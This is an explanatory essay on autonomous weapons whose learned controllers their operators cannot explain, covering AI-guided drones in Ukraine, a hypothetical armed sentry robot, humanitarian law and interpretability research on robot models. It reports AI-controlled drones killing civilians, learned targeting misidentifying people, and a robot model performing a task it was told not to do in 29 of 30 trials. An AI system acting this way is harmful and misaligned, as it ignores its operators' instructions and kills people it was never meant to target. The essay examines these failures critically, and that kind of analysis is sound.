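# Armed military robots whose decisions their operators cannot explain

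## Armed robots and the software that runs them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Since about 1980, warships have carried radar-guided guns that can fire on an incoming missile without waiting for an order. Israel's Harpy, a flying munition that homes in on enemy radars and crashes into them, dates from later in the same decade. Engineers wrote the rules for those machines line by line. A growing number of newer weapons instead depend on a learned controller, which is software, usually a neural network, whose rules for turning sensor data into action are produced by statistical fitting to large amounts of data. The soldiers who deploy these weapons mostly cannot trace how a camera image leads to a turn of the wheels or a shot, a condition usually called opacity.

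Engineers, lawyers and governments disagree about whether opacity makes an armed machine especially dangerous, and what armies should do if it does. The common definitions don't help much, because they lump old and new weapons together. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that critics find the US government's definition, which is close to the one above, broad enough to include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. The paper would instead single out systems that cannot work without machine learning, inherit its weaknesses, and use it to decide or advise on lethal force. This category includes software that only advises a commander, but not the early Harpy, which relies on simple tracking functions and behaves predictably. The dispute about robots is narrower, since it concerns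 machines that themselves move and use force.

### From sensor to shot

A weapon that finds its own target must detect an object, classify it, track it as it moves, select it as the target from everything in view, and engage it by firing at it or flying into it. A person, hand-written code or a learned model can do any of these steps, and weapons differ widely in how they divide the work.

| Step | Radar-guided gun | Drone with learned terminal guidance | Robot run by a vision-language-action model |
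|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Hand-written code | Pilot and neural network | One neural network for every step |
| Classify | Hand-written limits on speed and course | Pilot and neural network | Same network |
| Track | Hand-written code | Onboard vision software, after lock-on | Same network |
| Select | Hand-written rules, once the crew turns on the automatic mode | Pilot | Same network, given a verbal instruction |
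| Engage | Hand-written code | Onboard computer, for the last stretch | Same network, unless designers add a separate lock |

The Phalanx, an American 20-millimetre gun that many navies use as a last defence against missiles, is the classic radar-guided case. A search radar detects an object, and a computer works out its range, speed and heading. The program compares those figures with set limits to decide whether the object is fast enough to be a missile and could hit the ship. If so, a second radar tracks it and the gun fires, correcting its aim by following both the target and its own bullets. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of chaff, radar-reflecting strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse a missile, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri. An engineer who wants to know why the gun fired can look in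 the program for the condition that the chaff satisfied.

On a drone with learned terminal guidance, software takes over for the end of the flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law. In a field outside Kyiv, a pilot flew the drone by hand, used the video screen to target a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, and waited for the red flash that meant the drone had locked on. The pilot then let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The onboard computer can handle the last 500 metres, which would take 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. It runs a neural network that draws on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. The pilot selected the target, while the learned software helped recognise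 it and then flew the drone. If the lock moved from the chosen car to a similar one beside it, there might be no specific line of code that caused the error.

The five steps are not separately visible in a vision-language-action model, a single neural network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, is an early example. The model turns the image and the instruction into small units called tokens, processes them together much as a chatbot processes words, and produces a short string of numbers that stand for changes in the position and rotation of the robot's arm and gripper. The arm moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle starts again. When the instruction is to pick up an apple, the model's output need not show that it detected an apple or chose one apple over another. The network's calculations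 must accomplish both, but no engineer assigned either step to an identifiable part of the network.

If such a robot were armed, it would select a person to shoot using the same unlabelled arithmetic it uses to steer round a rock. Designers could constrain the model with hand-written code, such as a lock that blocks the trigger until a person releases it, and that lock would be as readable as the Phalanx's program. How opaque a weapon is therefore depends on which steps the learned part covers. A network that only keeps a chosen tank in the middle of the picture is much less worrying than one that chooses the target.

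### How engineers train a neural network

A neural network is a long formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, often millions or billions of them. To train one to recognise tanks, engineers collect images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and attach a label $y_i$ to each: tank or no tank. They start from random weights $\theta$, run the images through the formula $f_\theta$, and use a loss function $\ell$ to measure how far each output lies from its label. Training means lowering the average loss

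$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

by small steps. At each step a program computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves every weight a little the other way: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After enough repetitions the outputs match most of the labels. The same recipe can train a robot to move, if the label is the movement that a human operator made in the same situation (imitation learning). In reinforcement learning the program tries out actions, usually in simulation, and shifts the weights towards the ones that earned a high score.

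Engineers choose the data, the general shape of the formula and the loss, but not the reasons behind the network's decisions. If every tank in the training images stands in mud and nothing else does, a network that reacts to mud has the same loss as one that reacts to tanks, and the difference stays hidden until the network processes an image of a tank on a road. Engineers call a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which people use it distribution shift. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forest conditions that misidentifies vehicles in the desert.

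### What armies are using in late 2026

Most armed drones still have a pilot. Ukraine and Russia launch thousands of drones at each other every day, and in June 2026 people were still flying most of them, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne as *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026). Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, adds that up to that summer the two armies had used machine vision at scale only for the final lock-on, after an operator had chosen the target. The Lupynis, which dozens of Ukrainian units fly, works this way. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) also finds that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them is plausible within a few years.

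Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective", but NPR's reporter saw only one drone, without explosives, following one car. Azhnyuk also said that this kind of software can let a drone choose a target autonomously, while the head of the firm's test team insisted that humans select the target. Both statements can be true, and together they suggest that humans select the target because of a design decision, which the firm or its customers could reverse.

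Russia may already have used an armed drone that chooses its own target. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators hold that it was fully autonomous, and Meduza lists their grounds. The drones carried cameras but no antenna for contact with an operator, and the one that killed the civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which sent out radio signals. The wrecks contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. One module was unencrypted, so experts could examine its terrain images and code that showed which kinds of target the drone could recognise and attack. On this account, an operator programs the flight to a place such as a petrol station, and near the end the software picks the object to hit, in this case probably propane tanks.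 The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building beside the station and exploded short of its target.

A missing antenna shows that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but not that software selected the target, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The evidence for selection by software is the code, as described by Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. New York Times reporters photographed modules inside two other wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its product. This supports the claim about the hardware but not the claim about the code. The case is still fairly strong, and more detailed than outsiders usually get.

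The reports also disagree about what kind of first the strike was. The safest description is from Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who called it the first documented instance in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system caused civilian deaths. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia inflicted without a human in the loop. An Al Jazeera report, reprinted as Dominican Republic Post's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), describes the strike as Russia's first recorded use of a fully autonomous attack drone, which is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's statement that Russia had been testing such drones over the city since May.

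Ukraine runs its own trials in Crimea of systems that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. As of late August, nobody had reported deaths from them. Ukraine's stated principle is to keep a human in the loop on combat decisions. Marina Miron of King's College London, speaking about the command software of both armies, told Al Jazeera that outsiders cannot find out how far such assurances are true. In late November, as UN talks in Geneva closed, even activists said that drones that strike independently had appeared in select instances but had not been widely rolled out, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story.

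It is harder to tell whether software picks the targets of loitering munitions, which circle over an area before crashing into a target. Using public data up to 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Russia's Lancet and Turkey's Kargu as deployed, and write that the Lancet "reportedly" includes autonomous targeting. A deployed weapon is in use, but its software does not necessarily pick the targets. They also observe that a munition of this type may switch between a mode in which a human authorises the attack and one in which the AI executes it, and an observer on the ground cannot tell which mode is in use. A UN panel of experts on Libya drew attention in 2021 by writing that weapons such as the Kargu-2, programmed to attack without a data link, had hunted down retreating fighters the year before, but the panel did not show that software had chosen the targets.

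Ground robots are used heavily but with little autonomy. Ukrainian ground robots carried out a record 66,000 combat missions in the first half of 2026, according to the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita's *„Ukraiński Terminator”. Pierwsze roboty humanoidalne przechodzą testy* (2026), but much of what these robots do is haul supplies and evacuate the wounded, usually under remote control. Estonia's THeMIS, a tracked vehicle that has seen battlefield use in Ukraine, has autonomous navigation and "potentially targeting", according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues. Armed quadrupeds, or robot dogs, are at an earlier stage. Chinese soldiers displayed one with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia in May 2024, and US Marine special operations troops tested others with a gun mount in the same period. As far as is publicly known, a person controlled the trigger in both cases.

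The gap between claims and actual use is widest for humanoid robots. Foundation Future Industries, an American start-up, says its humanoids may become weapons by 2027, according to Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026). In 2026 the company gave Ukraine two Phantom MK-1 robots for trials in non-combat logistics and reconnaissance, InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) reports. The trials showed that a field robot needs sturdier joints, a longer battery life and the ability to get up after a fall.

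The company's software is of the learned kind. Népszava's *Terminátor helyett Phantom* (2026) says it is based on "world models", which construct scenes and objects from video and simulation data, and the company says its newest control system may need only 60 human demonstrations to learn one operation. The company supports military use on condition that a human makes the final decision on force, and does not rule out armed versions if the US military asks for them. It plans to start production in early 2027, but that date is the seller's own forecast, and in late October 2026 the company was behind on wages. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, expects cost and the limits of the technology to favour much simpler wheeled machines, which seems right for the next few years at least.

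### Three rules for any attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, sets the same three main rules for attackers whatever software their weapons run. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions states them most fully. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. They may not target civilians, except while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. They also may not target soldiers who surrender or whose wounds have put them out of action. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Precautions require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, to give warning where circumstances permit, and to call off the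 attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

Only part of this resembles image recognition. A camera can pick up a uniform or a rifle, but surrender and direct participation depend on what people are doing and what they mean by it. Proportionality is a judgement about a particular attack, made before anyone knows how it will turn out. The law also places duties on people, since a commander has to estimate the expected harm, verify the target and cancel the attack if necessary. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace*, a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) warn that "black box" systems make it harder to assess whether a system deserves trust and may sometimes hamper investigations into alleged violations. They also think that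 AI could improve compliance, for example by building detailed proportionality assessments into command decisions. The same system could well behave better on average and be harder to explain afterwards.

### A sentry robot

A hypothetical tracked robot carries a machine gun, a daylight camera and a thermal camera. Its unit has placed it in a fenced zone around an ammunition depot and set it to engage armed intruders. A learned controller drives it, aims the gun and can fire. A supervisor some distance away watches the video and can order the robot to stop. Such a machine is plausible, since the systems that Simmons-Edler and colleagues list include TAIWS, a border defence robot that the Indian Army has demonstrated.

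Identifying an armed intruder takes a good deal of judgement. When a robot's thermal camera detects a warm shape at a fence at night, the controller must respond correctly whether the shape is a raider with a rifle, a farmer with a long-handled hoe who has come through a gap after a stray goat, or a soldier from the robot's own side returning from patrol. It must also respond correctly if, ten seconds later, the raider has put the rifle on the ground and raised both hands. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a related failure, in which an autonomous system on a border patrol mistakes warning shots for hostile fire and returns fire or recommends doing so.

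An older design would give a sentry robot a simple rule, such as to fire at any warm moving object above a certain size inside the fence. Everyone in the unit would understand the rule, but the robot would shoot a farmer who wandered in. A robot with a learned controller might well spare the farmer nine times out of ten, or ninety-nine out of a hundred, but no one in the unit could say what in the image made the difference. Anyone who objects to the learned controller therefore has to explain why opacity matters even when the robot wrongly shoots fewer people on average.

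Critics of such weapons make that case in several ways, but most versions fit into five premises.

1. The people who use the machine cannot read the reasoning by which its controller gets from sensor data to action.
2. Testing does not fully make up for this.
3. A body and a weapon turn the controller's errors into deaths before anyone can correct them.
4. A human supervisor cannot supply the missing understanding.
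5. Law and morality require the people who use force to foresee its effects and to answer for them.

The conclusion is that machines like the sentry should not decide to use lethal force, or should do so only within narrow limits.

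## What it means not to understand a machine's decision

The first premise in the case against weapons like the sentry is that the people who use the machine cannot read its controller's reasoning. Whether this is true depends on which people are meant and what they want to know. The engineer who trained the robot's network, the lawyer who approved it for service and the soldier watching its video feed each lack different knowledge, and information that would help the engineer may be useless to the soldier.

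### Opaque to whom?

Much of the philosophical writing on this starts from a definition that Paul Humphreys gave in 2009 for computer simulations in science, and which Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, applies to machine learning. A system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the steps and states that someone could cite to explain the output. If $E(S)$ is the set of such elements in system $S$, and $K(X,t)$ is everything that person $X$ knows at time $t$, then

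$$S \text{ is opaque to } X \text{ at } t \iff E(S) \not\subseteq K(X,t).$$

This makes opacity a relation between a system and a person. The same controller can be opaque to a gunner but clear to its designer, and an investigation can later make it clear to someone who did not understand it before.

Taken literally, the definition is too strict, since it makes a rifle opaque to any soldier who cannot explain how the powder burns. Zednik avoids this by making the relevant elements depend on the person's job. Someone who feeds a system its inputs needs to know what it does with them. Someone who acts on the outputs, or judges the action later, needs to know why the system produced them, in terms of things in the world such as rifles and uniforms. Usually only engineers need to know how the internal variables produce the result. Zednik retells an old story, probably apocryphal, about a network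 that told enemy tanks from friendly ones by the weather in the photographs, which is the same kind of mistake as reacting to mud instead of tanks. An officer who knew only what the network did, not why, would have trusted it.

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) examines a military operation to kill or capture someone whom a machine learning system helps to find. Armies and contractors create the system, analysts operate it, a mission commander gives the order, and a tribunal may examine the order afterwards. The target would also want an explanation, mainly to evade attack. In this scheme, a commander decides whether to act on the system's output, but no one makes that decision when a robot sentry can fire by itself. The officer who places the robot at the depot decides hours or days earlier, before there is any output to explain, and so needs to understand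 how the robot generally behaves in similar places.

A person might fail to understand three things about such a robot: a single output (why it fired at 2.14 a.m.), its general behaviour (what it tends to fire at) and its inner workings (how the network turns pixels into a trigger signal). Designers need to understand the inner workings if they want to repair a fault rather than retrain the network without knowing whether that will fix it. Testers study general behaviour, and William Boothby, a retired legal officer of the Royal Air Force, says they must also check whether the system reliably warns its operator when it is not working as designed. In the usual process, as Boothby describes it in *AI, the Box, and the Black* (Lieber Institute, 2026), the legal reviewer relies on the testers' report and considers only the circumstances in which the army intends to use the weapon. The commander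 may then assume that a weapon the state has issued is lawful within the limits set out in its documents. The operator has to make sense of single outputs as they happen, and an investigator has to do so months later.

Under this arrangement, a commander's ignorance is normally harmless because somebody further up the chain has the missing knowledge. With a learned controller, there may be no such person. In *Deep opacity and AI*, Müller (2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Opacity is shallow if the institution that runs a system could find out the reasons for an output but doesn't pass them on. It is standard, or "black box", if the institution's experts do not know the reasons either, and deep if they have no way to find out. Müller writes mainly about data protection, where the typical victim of shallow opacity is a customer whose bank has refused them a credit card. But the paper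 also includes "target identified and engaged" among the outputs that may reach people without a reason.

### Secrecy, lack of skill and the nature of the model

The remedy for opacity depends on its source. In her 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'*, Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, distinguished three sources: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical skill, and the nature of learned models.

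Armies keep the details of their weapons secret from enemies, and companies keep them secret from competitors and often from customers. Ukrainian experts could study the Molniya's code because one module was unencrypted. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, Marijan (2025) points out that secrecy also has a safety argument, since an enemy who learns how a system works may be able to corrupt its training data or interfere with its operation. Whoever holds the secret can end this kind of opacity by sharing it, for instance with an ally's inspectors.

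A more ordinary reason operators cannot explain a machine's decision is that they lack the skill. Most of the sailors who stand watch near the Phalanx gun cannot read its program, though an engineer can. The navy can train the sailors, or keep an engineer on call to tell them why the gun fired. Few people find the Phalanx sinister just because most sailors cannot read its program.

A skilled engineer with full access to the sentry's network could examine every weight and follow every multiplication between the thermal image and the decision to fire, and still not learn whether the rifle or the posture of the man holding it made the difference. Burrell traced this to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. Developers usually have all the weights, yet Zednik notes that they are often the first to ask for further explanation. Researchers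 can recover parts of what a network computes, but neither disclosure nor a training course can replace that research.

Kwik and van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, explain why armies end up with models of this sort anyway. Commanders want machines that react faster than people and keep working when the enemy jams the radio link. These demands move the software from the open sky and sea, where there are few obstacles, to places like towns. Hand-written rules work badly there because the machine's sensors pick up only part of the scene, the scene changes while the computer is calculating, and allies, civilians and enemies all affect what happens next. Kwik and van Engers also warn against looking only at the part of the software that fires. The same vision software may steer a robot and recognise its targets, so a fault that seems to concern driving can affect who gets shot.

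In practice, the reasons for not understanding a machine's decision overlap. The officer at the depot may lack the clearance to see the test results, the training to make sense of them, and any way to interpret the network. It helps to identify which of these is the obstacle before blaming the neural network, because a ministry's refusal to publish its error rates, for example, is not caused by the network's mathematics.

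### Five words that people mix up

Writers on military AI use several related words inconsistently. Tomsett and colleagues, for instance, define interpretability by what a person gains from the information a system provides, while many engineers use the word for a property of the model itself. The definitions below give each word a separate meaning.

| Word | Meaning | Example from the sentry |
|---|---|---|
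| Interpretability | How far someone can read a model's internal computation and describe it correctly | An engineer finds the part of the network that responds to rifles |
| Explainability | How far someone can account for outputs in terms a user can grasp, truly or only plausibly | After a shot, the screen highlights the rifle in the image |
| Predictability | How well a person can say in advance what the system will do in given circumstances | The commander knows that it will not fire at a man with raised hands |
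| Reliability | How often the system performs its task correctly under stated conditions | It judges 99 out of 100 figures correctly in night trials |
| Traceability | How far someone can reconstruct afterwards the data, software versions and steps behind an output | Logs preserve the software version and the image from the moment of the shot |

An explanation can be easy to grasp and also false. If the highlighting on the screen comes from separate software that only approximates the network, the rifle it marks may have had nothing to do with the shot. Traceability is easier to achieve but explains less. With good logs, an investigator could replay the shot at the farmer a hundred times and get the same result every time without learning why the machine fired. Marijan quotes an Israeli colonel who was sometimes willing to say of an AI system then in use, "I'm satisfied with traceability,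 not explainability". The colonel seems to have used "traceability" more broadly, to mean knowing and monitoring the parts of the process that matter without knowing what every "neuron" does. Marijan replies that this may be enough for the system's user, but that a war crimes investigator needs some explanation to establish whether the machine malfunctioned or a human was at fault.

Reliability and predictability are the pair most worth separating. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the body that watches over the law of armed conflict, does so in a report on the technical side of human control, ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). Reliability is about how often a system fails, and predictability is about how it will perform in a particular circumstance. Suppose that in trials the sentry misjudges 100 of 10,000 figures at the fence, an error rate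 of

$$\frac{100}{10{,}000} = 1\%.$$

If all 100 were people carrying long tools, a commander can keep the robot away from farmland. If the 100 have nothing visible in common, the commander knows that the robot will misjudge roughly one figure in a hundred, but not which one. Both robots are equally reliable, but only the one with a recognisable weakness is predictable enough for the commander to plan around.

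The ICRC report also distinguishes predictability in the narrow sense, which means knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, from predictability in the broad sense, which means knowing the outcome. Every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense, because something in its surroundings triggers the attack and the user does not know the exact target, time or place. Machine learning makes the process unpredictable as well.

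In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Holland Michel (2020) begins with the demand that AI do what people expect, and do so for intelligible reasons. According to Marijan, Holland Michel prefers "understandability" to "explainability" because the word covers the person's capacities as well as the software's properties, and because it does not suggest that the machine is an agent explaining itself. The study also distinguishes technical predictability, which means that a system goes on acting as its testing or training data would lead one to expect, from operational predictability, which means that the soldiers who use it can anticipate what it will do. A drone might be technically predictable and still surprise a platoon that has had it for only a week.

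Understanding helps with prediction, because someone who knows what a system responds to can work out what it will do in a situation that nobody tested. But a manufacturer could not give a system a fixed score for predictability or understandability. In a summary of the institute's research, *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) stress that both change with the user's ability to understand the system and with the surroundings. They also describe a paradox of "known unknowns". Users, like the commander with the patternless one per cent, may be unable to foresee a particular failure but can foresee that there will be failures, because all autonomous systems fail.

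Holland Michel concludes that responsible military use requires systems that are both highly understandable and highly predictable. The ICRC (2026) goes further and wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. That wording combines several failings, and some weapons have only one of them.

### Four hard cases

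An anti-personnel landmine is one of the simplest weapons. Pressure on a plate sets off a fuse, and the soldier who lays the mine understands it completely. But nobody chooses who will step on it, and a child who weighs enough will set it off just as a soldier would. In the ICRC's terms, the mine has nearly perfect narrow predictability and very poor broad predictability, since the soldier knows exactly how it works but not whom it will kill, or in which decade. The same is true to a lesser degree of many autonomous weapons. The ICRC report cites a 2017 survey that found 49 existing systems that fit the committee's definition, and it observes that such weapons generally run on simple rules. The objection to landmines is that their rule ignores the difference between fighters and civilians, not that it is opaque. If anything, transparency made mines easier to condemn, because anyone can see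 that a pressure plate cannot recognise a child. The committee's later position paper, ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025), treats mines as a special case in a separate part.

Now take an invented gun turret that detects any warm body in its zone and, once a minute, fires at it with a probability of one in six, as if someone had thrown a die. Everyone who uses it knows the rule. They can calculate the chance that it fires at least once in ten minutes on somebody who stays in the zone:

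$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{10} \approx 0.84.$$

Nobody can predict any single shot from the turret, but people understand the turret perfectly well. It is repugnant because nothing about the victim affects the decision to fire, so it cannot respect the rule of distinction. Randomness is not objectionable by itself. Kwik and van Engers mention that designers may build some in so that enemies cannot learn to manipulate a machine, and hardly anyone would mind a sentry that chose its patrol route at random.

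To a commander, an opaque network whose mistakes have no visible pattern looks a lot like this turret, which operates by chance with known odds. But the network is worse in one respect, because its odds can change with conditions and a die's do not. The sentry's one per cent holds for conditions like those in the trials. In fog, or at harvest time, the true figure might be a tenth of a per cent or thirty per cent, with no rule for working it out beforehand.

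Hand-written code can be opaque too. A weapon's targeting program might grow to several million lines over twenty years, written by hundreds of programmers, most of whom have left. Each line is readable, but no one could understand the whole. Before an attack, its users may be no better able to predict what it will do than the users of a neural network, because two old rules can interact in a way that nobody has noticed. After the attack, an engineer with the logs can follow the one path that the program took, find the condition that was satisfied by mistake, and change it. An engineer can also follow the path through a network, but it consists of millions of multiplications, none of which has a meaning attached to it. The large program's opacity is still a problem, but more time and money would reduce it, and any single output can still be explained.

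In the last case, a navy replaces the hand-written classifier on a ship's gun with a neural network whose one task is to tell incoming missiles from everything else on the radar, and uses it only on the open sea. The network has made no mistakes in years of trials, but its designers can't explain how it identifies missiles. Most people would rightly worry far less about this gun than about the landmine. When the task is narrow and the surroundings vary little, there is less need to understand how the network works. The ICRC observed in 2019 that armies already restricted most of their autonomous weapons in similar ways. They used them to protect ships and bases, against objects rather than people, mostly for limited periods, and almost always with a human supervisor.

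Opacity still matters when conditions differ from those in the record, or when something has gone wrong and people need to find out why. If the navy moved the ship's gun to a harbour full of fishing boats and gulls, its perfect record would be weak evidence of what it would do there. If the gun fired at a cloud of chaff, as the Jarrett's Phalanx did in 1991, no engineer could look up the condition that the chaff satisfied. Both problems are likely in the sentry's job, because people who come to a fence at night vary much more than missiles do.

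### How much a user of force needs to know

To understand a weapon's decisions, its user might need only functional knowledge, which covers what the weapon does in different conditions and when it becomes unreliable. Or the user might also need to know the mechanism that produces its outputs.

The case for functional knowledge starts from the fact that people already use technology they don't fully understand. In the podcast *Predictability & understanding technology* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, points out that the three speakers could talk over an online platform because they knew how to use it, though none of them fully understood how it worked. Commanders also send out soldiers without knowing what goes on in their brains. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) makes a similar argument.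 In Marijan's summary, a commander who knows when a system will work correctly and when it won't, and who acts on that knowledge, can use it ethically and lawfully. Explanations are more useful to designers and troubleshooters. They may even do harm in the field, because soldiers who hear that a system is explainable may assume it makes fewer mistakes and check it less.

The functional standard of Minor and colleagues requires the user to be able to state, before using the weapon, the external conditions that will cause it to apply force. This is easy for a landmine, but Moyes thinks it may be impossible for a network that has learned to recognise tanks, since the user can say only that it attacks things that look like tanks in some abstract way that nobody can specify. The group would accept a ban on weapons that fail this test. It regards a system that changes its own target profile after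 deployment as plainly unacceptable, because no user could have described the new profile in advance. Although the standard concerns behaviour, an ordinary learned controller may not meet it unless someone has gained some knowledge of the network's mechanism by finding out which features of the scene it responds to.

Those who want knowledge of mechanism can add that a record of good behaviour covers only the situations in the record, and that people need to know what produced the behaviour to predict it elsewhere with any confidence. Boothby asks whether acceptable test results are enough when the system may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons, and may later apply the same logic with disastrous results. A manual that describes typical behaviour also won't explain why a robot did something unusual, but Spazian and colleagues point out that an assessment after an attack has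 to establish why the system behaved as it did and whether the people responsible reasonably anticipated the effects.

However, a complete account of the mechanism would not help the officer at the depot, who could not understand it and would have no time to read it. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, a 2025 paper on the governance of AI, argues that opacity is not unethical in itself and that explanations should fit the role of the person who receives them. The paper is about institutions in general, but the point applies to weapons too.

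The most reasonable position seems to be that the commander needs functional knowledge, and that someone else must understand the mechanism well enough to justify what the commander is told about untested conditions. If nobody does, the army should use the weapon only in conditions that closely match its trials. A useful sentence in the sentry robot's manual might be "fires at people who hold a long object at hip height, including farm tools". An officer who read that could see, without knowing anything about neural networks, that the robot should not guard a depot next to a field.

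## How much of a robot's reasoning can be read

An engineer with full access to the sentry's weights still could not tell why it fired. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes the same problem in chatbots. Since 2025 several groups have tried to solve it for robots, and their results show how far the first premise holds. They worked with driving software and with robot arms that move bowls and blocks, mostly in simulation. None of these systems was armed, but they use the kind of network that could run a sentry.

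DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*, by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, describes the goal as helping end users understand, trust and manage AI systems. Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017) listed the questions that a user should be able to get answered, including "Why did you do that?" and "When do you fail?" Some teams built more readable models and better ways to present explanations, and others studied the psychology of explanation. No single method suited every user and task, and explanations helped most when the task was hard or the AI was wrong. The programme ended before the first vision-language-action models appeared, so researchers have had to ask the same questions again about much larger networks.

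### Heat maps over the camera image

A heat map colours the parts of a picture that most affected a network's output. The usual method works out how much the output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. If $s$ is the strength of the sentry's signal to fire and $x_p$ is the brightness of pixel $p$, a program computes

$$\left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

for every pixel and paints the large values red. Another method replaces parts of the input one at a time. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) applies it to vision-language-action models: a program swaps one image patch, or one word of the instruction, for an average taken from the training data, and measures how far the robot's output shifts.

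Suppose the map is red around the farmer's hoe. The engineer knows which pixels matter, but not what the network responds to in them. It might be the length of the hoe, the line it makes across a warm body, or the way the farmer's arms bend to hold it.

Replacing patches one at a time can also hide a cause. If the network fires at anyone who holds a long object or who crouches, and the farmer does both, then covering only the hoe or only the bent legs changes nothing, and each patch looks irrelevant although together they led to the shot. Some heat maps barely depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced much the same map, because they mostly traced the edges of objects.

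Changing the scene itself is safer. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They used an image editor to delete the object that a driving model had named as its reason for a manoeuvre, along with its shadow and reflections, and then ran the model again. They discarded images that still showed traces of the object, such as the red glare of a deleted car's tail-lights. An engineer could edit the hoe out of the farmer's hands in the same way.

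### Probes

Other methods use activations, the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier. Researchers collect activation vectors $h$ from many moments, label each one (rifle or no rifle), and find weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w^\top h + b$ is positive when there is a rifle and negative when there isn't. If the probe works on new images, the layer contains information about rifles.

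A robot's network may not use the information that can be read from it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) ran more than 420,000 trials on six robot models, five of which take verbal instructions. A probe of the late layers of those five could identify the kind of instruction the robot had received with over 99% accuracy. Yet the instruction usually made much less difference to what the robot did when the scene made the task obvious. When told *not* to do a task, π0.5, a model from the American firm Physical Intelligence, did it in 29 of 30 trials. The models also differed a great deal. On one set of tasks, with no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96% of the time, while SmolVLA failed in all 500 attempts.

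A probe might detect raised hands in the sentry robot's activations every time, and the robot might still shoot people who surrender. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify the robot.

### Changing the activations

To find out whether a network uses some piece of information, researchers change it and watch the robot. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, were the first to do this with vision-language-action models. Each layer of such a model contains a block of neurons whose output is

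$$\sum_i a_i(x)\, w_i,$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the activity of neuron $i$ for the input $x$ and $w_i$ is a fixed vector. Because these models grew out of language models, a program can translate each $w_i$ into the words whose probability it raises most. Häon and colleagues picked out groups of neurons whose words suggested "slow", "fast", "low" or "high", and held the activity of one group at a constant value while the robot worked.

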